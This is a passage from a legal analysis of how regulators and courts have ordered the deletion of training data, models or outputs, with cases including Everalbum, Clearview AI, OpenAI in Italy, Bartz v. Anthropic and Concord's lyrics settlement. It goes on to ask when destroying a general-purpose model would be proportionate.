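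On the same day, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether those models survive elsewhere, for example as licensed copies or in models derived from them.

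### Why a general-purpose model is different

Everalbum's models only recognized faces, and its users' photos were a substantial part of their training data. The company could train replacements on photos of other people. Now called Paravision, it says it uses public datasets, photos of employees who consented in writing, and images from suppliers who must obtain consent. A company with a small recommendation model could similarly retrain it on data from customers who had consented, probably within days.

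A large language model is trained on far more sources and used for far more tasks. At 1,000 tokens a page, the woman's 40 pages would make up four billionths of a training set of ten trillion tokens. The Everalbum order sets no minimum share of unlawfully obtained data, so an order in the same terms would require a developer to destroy the entire model if it had obtained even one of those pages unlawfully.

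The order would also affect people who had nothing to do with the violation. Thousands of businesses may have built products on the model, and some will have fine-tuned their own versions. If the developer used the model to generate training data for its successor, the successor might also count as "Affected Work Product". None of the FTC orders involved downstream use on that scale.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

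In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, including better information, age checks, a valid legal basis for training and a way for people to object. OpenAI also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible.

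OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct inaccuracies but would let people request erasure of information they considered inaccurate. The Garante let ChatGPT return at the end of April but continued its investigation. It had asked for erasure but didn't require OpenAI to show that it had removed anything from the model's weights. OpenAI could plausibly treat suppressing outputs as sufficient, although the Garante never ruled that it was.

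In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", giving people too little information and failing to notify the Garante properly of the 2023 breach. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante could have used its finding of unlawful training to demand changes to the model, but neither the fine nor the campaign required any.

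The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the court decided the case on jurisdiction and didn't examine the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment normally leads on cross-border processing. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the investigation began, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante issued its decision.

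The annulment therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had a legal basis for training or handled erasure adequately. It leaves Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which already has both of noyb's complaints, as the authority most likely to decide whether OpenAI must change its weights. The Commission's first court action over a chatbot also concerned training data. In 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over Grok, and the social network X undertook not to train Grok on certain public posts by European users.

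### Clearview's photographs

European authorities have issued much tougher deletion orders against Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photos from the web and sells face searches to the police. Clearview's software turns each face into a template, a list of numbers like Everalbum's embeddings. When a customer uploads a photo, the software finds the closest templates in the database.

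In 2021 the Hamburg authority told Clearview to delete the template of one man who had complained. In 2022, Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million for processing biometric data without a legal basis and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a similar order on jurisdictional grounds, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025.

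The French authority gave Clearview two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and in 2023 the authority ordered it to pay a further €5.2 million. Clearview's chief executive had argued that nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French. Developers of language models similarly argue that they can't find a person in the weights, but a photo and its template are separate records that Clearview could delete.

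The orders covered photos and templates, but did not require Clearview to destroy the neural network that calculates the templates. They are therefore good precedents for deleting the woman's pages from a training dataset, and for the view that numbers derived from a person can be personal data. They don't establish how a developer must deal with weights shaped by the combined data of millions of people.

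### Which books Anthropic destroys and which it keeps

The largest copyright settlement over AI training also concerned stored files. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The judge found the training to be fair use but let the claim over the pirated library go to trial. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, before fees and expenses.

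Under Bartz v. Anthropic's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the original pirated files and any copies made from them within 30 days of the final judgment. It may keep its scans, any copies made from those scans, and anything another legal duty requires it to preserve. It must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, but the clause doesn't provide for outside inspection.

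The authors gave up claims over the past copying of these books, including for training. They kept any claims over what Anthropic's models output and over anything the company did after 25 August 2025. Anthropic stated that no part of the pirated datasets was in the training data of its commercially released language models. This helps explain why no models had to be deleted, since deleting the released models would not have removed anything derived from the pirated files.

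The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released. If Anthropic trained an internal model on the pirated books and the model memorised one, its weights could arguably count as a copy that originated from the pirated file. Cooper and Grimmelmann's theory of memorisation supports that reading. But the clause is headed "Dataset Destruction Obligations", which suggests the parties had files in mind.

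One author asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to order the deletion of AI models. The judge replied in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that such requests went beyond the settlement and its remedies. She did not decide whether a court could order deletion after a trial.

### Lyrics that Claude must not print

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. They asked for an interim injunction covering both outputs and training. The parties settled the request about outputs in an agreement that the judge approved in January 2025. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against printing lyrics and apply them to new models. It may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective.

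If the publishers find that the guardrails have failed, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and explain in writing what it will do or why it won't act. The court can resolve any remaining dispute. In March 2025 the judge refused the publishers' other request, for an interim ban on training with their lyrics, because its scope was unclear and they hadn't shown irreparable harm.

The agreement makes output suppression an enforceable obligation. The publishers can check compliance themselves by typing prompts, whereas an outsider has no comparable way to check that a company has destroyed a model. But the publishers can test only the prompts they think of, and the agreement doesn't resolve whether Claude's weights contain their lyrics or whether the training was lawful.

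The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a copyright chapter. Developers who sign it promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms and give rights holders a way to complain. If they release a model under an open-source licence, they must warn users in its documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

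Developers can implement the safeguards by using filters or by reducing memorisation during training, and the code doesn't require them to remove a work from existing weights. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta refused. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duty under the EU's AI Act to have a copyright policy. The code doesn't replace copyright law, though, so following it would not be a defence to an order like the one in Munich.

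### Destruction and takedown in American copyright law

American copyright law might let courts order the destruction of model weights. Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion is not infringement* (2025), lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as part of a final judgment, along with plates, moulds, masters, film negatives and "other articles" from which such copies can be reproduced. The *New York Times* relied on this section in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, which asked for the destruction of all language models and training sets that incorporate its work.

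A publisher could argue that the weights are an infringing copy, or that they are an article for making copies. The second argument doesn't require the model to count as a copy. But a language model mostly produces text that infringes nothing, unlike a printing plate or a film negative, which exists to reproduce a particular work. A court could reasonably treat the model more like a photocopier, and it would be unlikely to order a photocopier destroyed just because someone had used it to copy a novel.

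The court also has discretion, since Section 503(b) uses the word "may". "Other reasonable disposition" could include an order to retrain a model without the works, or to change its weights and prove the result by testing. An output filter would be harder to describe as a disposition of the copy, because the developer would still have the copy and could use it as before. A court could order a filter under its separate power to grant injunctions.

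Websites usually deal with infringing uploads through Section 512 of the same Act. A rights holder sends the site a notice that identifies the work and gives enough information to find the infringing material. The site avoids liability for damages if it then acts promptly to "remove, or disable access to" the material. American law thus expressly allows a site to block access to a hosted file instead of deleting it.

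A developer can't easily apply that rule to an article in its model. The protection covers material that a website stores at a user's direction, but the developer chose the training data itself. The newspaper can identify its article but can't point to its location in the weights, as it could with a link to an uploaded file. Section 512 also lets uploaders send a counter-notice, because a site that obeyed every notice would remove lawful material, but here there is no uploader to object.

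The procedure fits better when someone uploads a finished model to a public repository. The weights are then a hosted file with an address, which the repository can take down. But if the newspaper showed that the model contained its article, complying with the notice would remove the entire model, including everything unrelated to the newspaper.

### When destroying a whole model is proportionate

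These are the main duties in the cases above and in the EU code, sorted by what had to go.

| | Output | Training data or stored records | Model | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | | Delete | Delete | Sworn statements |
| WW/Kurbo | | Delete | Delete, if any existed | Compliance reports |
| Rite Aid | | Delete | Delete | Written confirmation and yearly certification |
| Clearview in France | | Delete | | Clearview had to supply proof and didn't |
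| OpenAI in Italy, 2024 | | | | A court annulled the decision |
| *Bartz* | | Delete pirated files only | | Written certification |
| *Concord* | Block lyrics | | | Publishers can test and complain |
| EU code | Prevent infringing copies | | | Oversight by the EU's AI Office |

Companies had to delete narrow models when the disputed data were central to them. For general-purpose models, the duties in the table cover outputs or files outside the weights. No one in these cases had to show through technical tests that a model had lost the data, so the cases offer little guidance on how a regulator would judge a claim of unlearning.

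The case for destroying a model is partly about incentives. Chopra argued that Everalbum had to give up what it had gained by deceiving users. Section 5 doesn't let the FTC fine a company for a first offence, so Everalbum would have lost very little by breaking its promises if it had kept its models. Destroying a model also avoids relying on unlearning methods that may only hide the data.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), an American group that promotes free enterprise, raised open questions about intellectual property. A model combines the disputed data with a company's own code, skill and lawful data, and a company that has to destroy the model loses all of these. That loss was tolerable for Everalbum, but destroying a large language model could be grossly disproportionate, particularly if the violation concerned a few pages.

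The share of tokens can also make a violation look too small. At 100,000 tokens a book, the 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement would be about half a percent of a ten-trillion-token training set. Long, carefully edited books may be worth much more to a developer than the same amount of ordinary web text. An authority should therefore ask how much the unlawful data improved the model, which a developer could estimate by training small models with and without that data.

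Cost alone is a weak defence for the richest developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated library, roughly three to twelve times Denain and Wu's estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations. A company that can afford such a settlement could also pay to retrain, although it might lose more from withdrawing a popular product for months. A small company or a university might have to close its project. A rule requiring developers to delete every tainted model would then favour the richest companies, which could train almost the same model again without the disputed data.

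The European Data Protection Board's opinion allows regulators to order the erasure of a whole model only if doing so is proportionate. The case for erasure would be strong if a company had built a diagnostic model mainly from stolen patient files and the model readily reproduced them. The harm would be serious, and removing a few records wouldn't protect patients.

The woman's 40 pages don't justify destroying a general-purpose model straight away, even if the developer processed them unlawfully. An authority could require the developer to filter her address immediately, delete the pages from its datasets, and change the weights by a fixed date. The developer would then have to let the authority test the unfiltered model. If the model still produced the address, the authority could set a date for retiring it and require the developer to leave the pages out of its replacement.

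A staged order of this kind wouldn't work for published weights, because it wouldn't reach copies people have already downloaded. An authority could act against recipients that have their own duties, but it would have to find them first.
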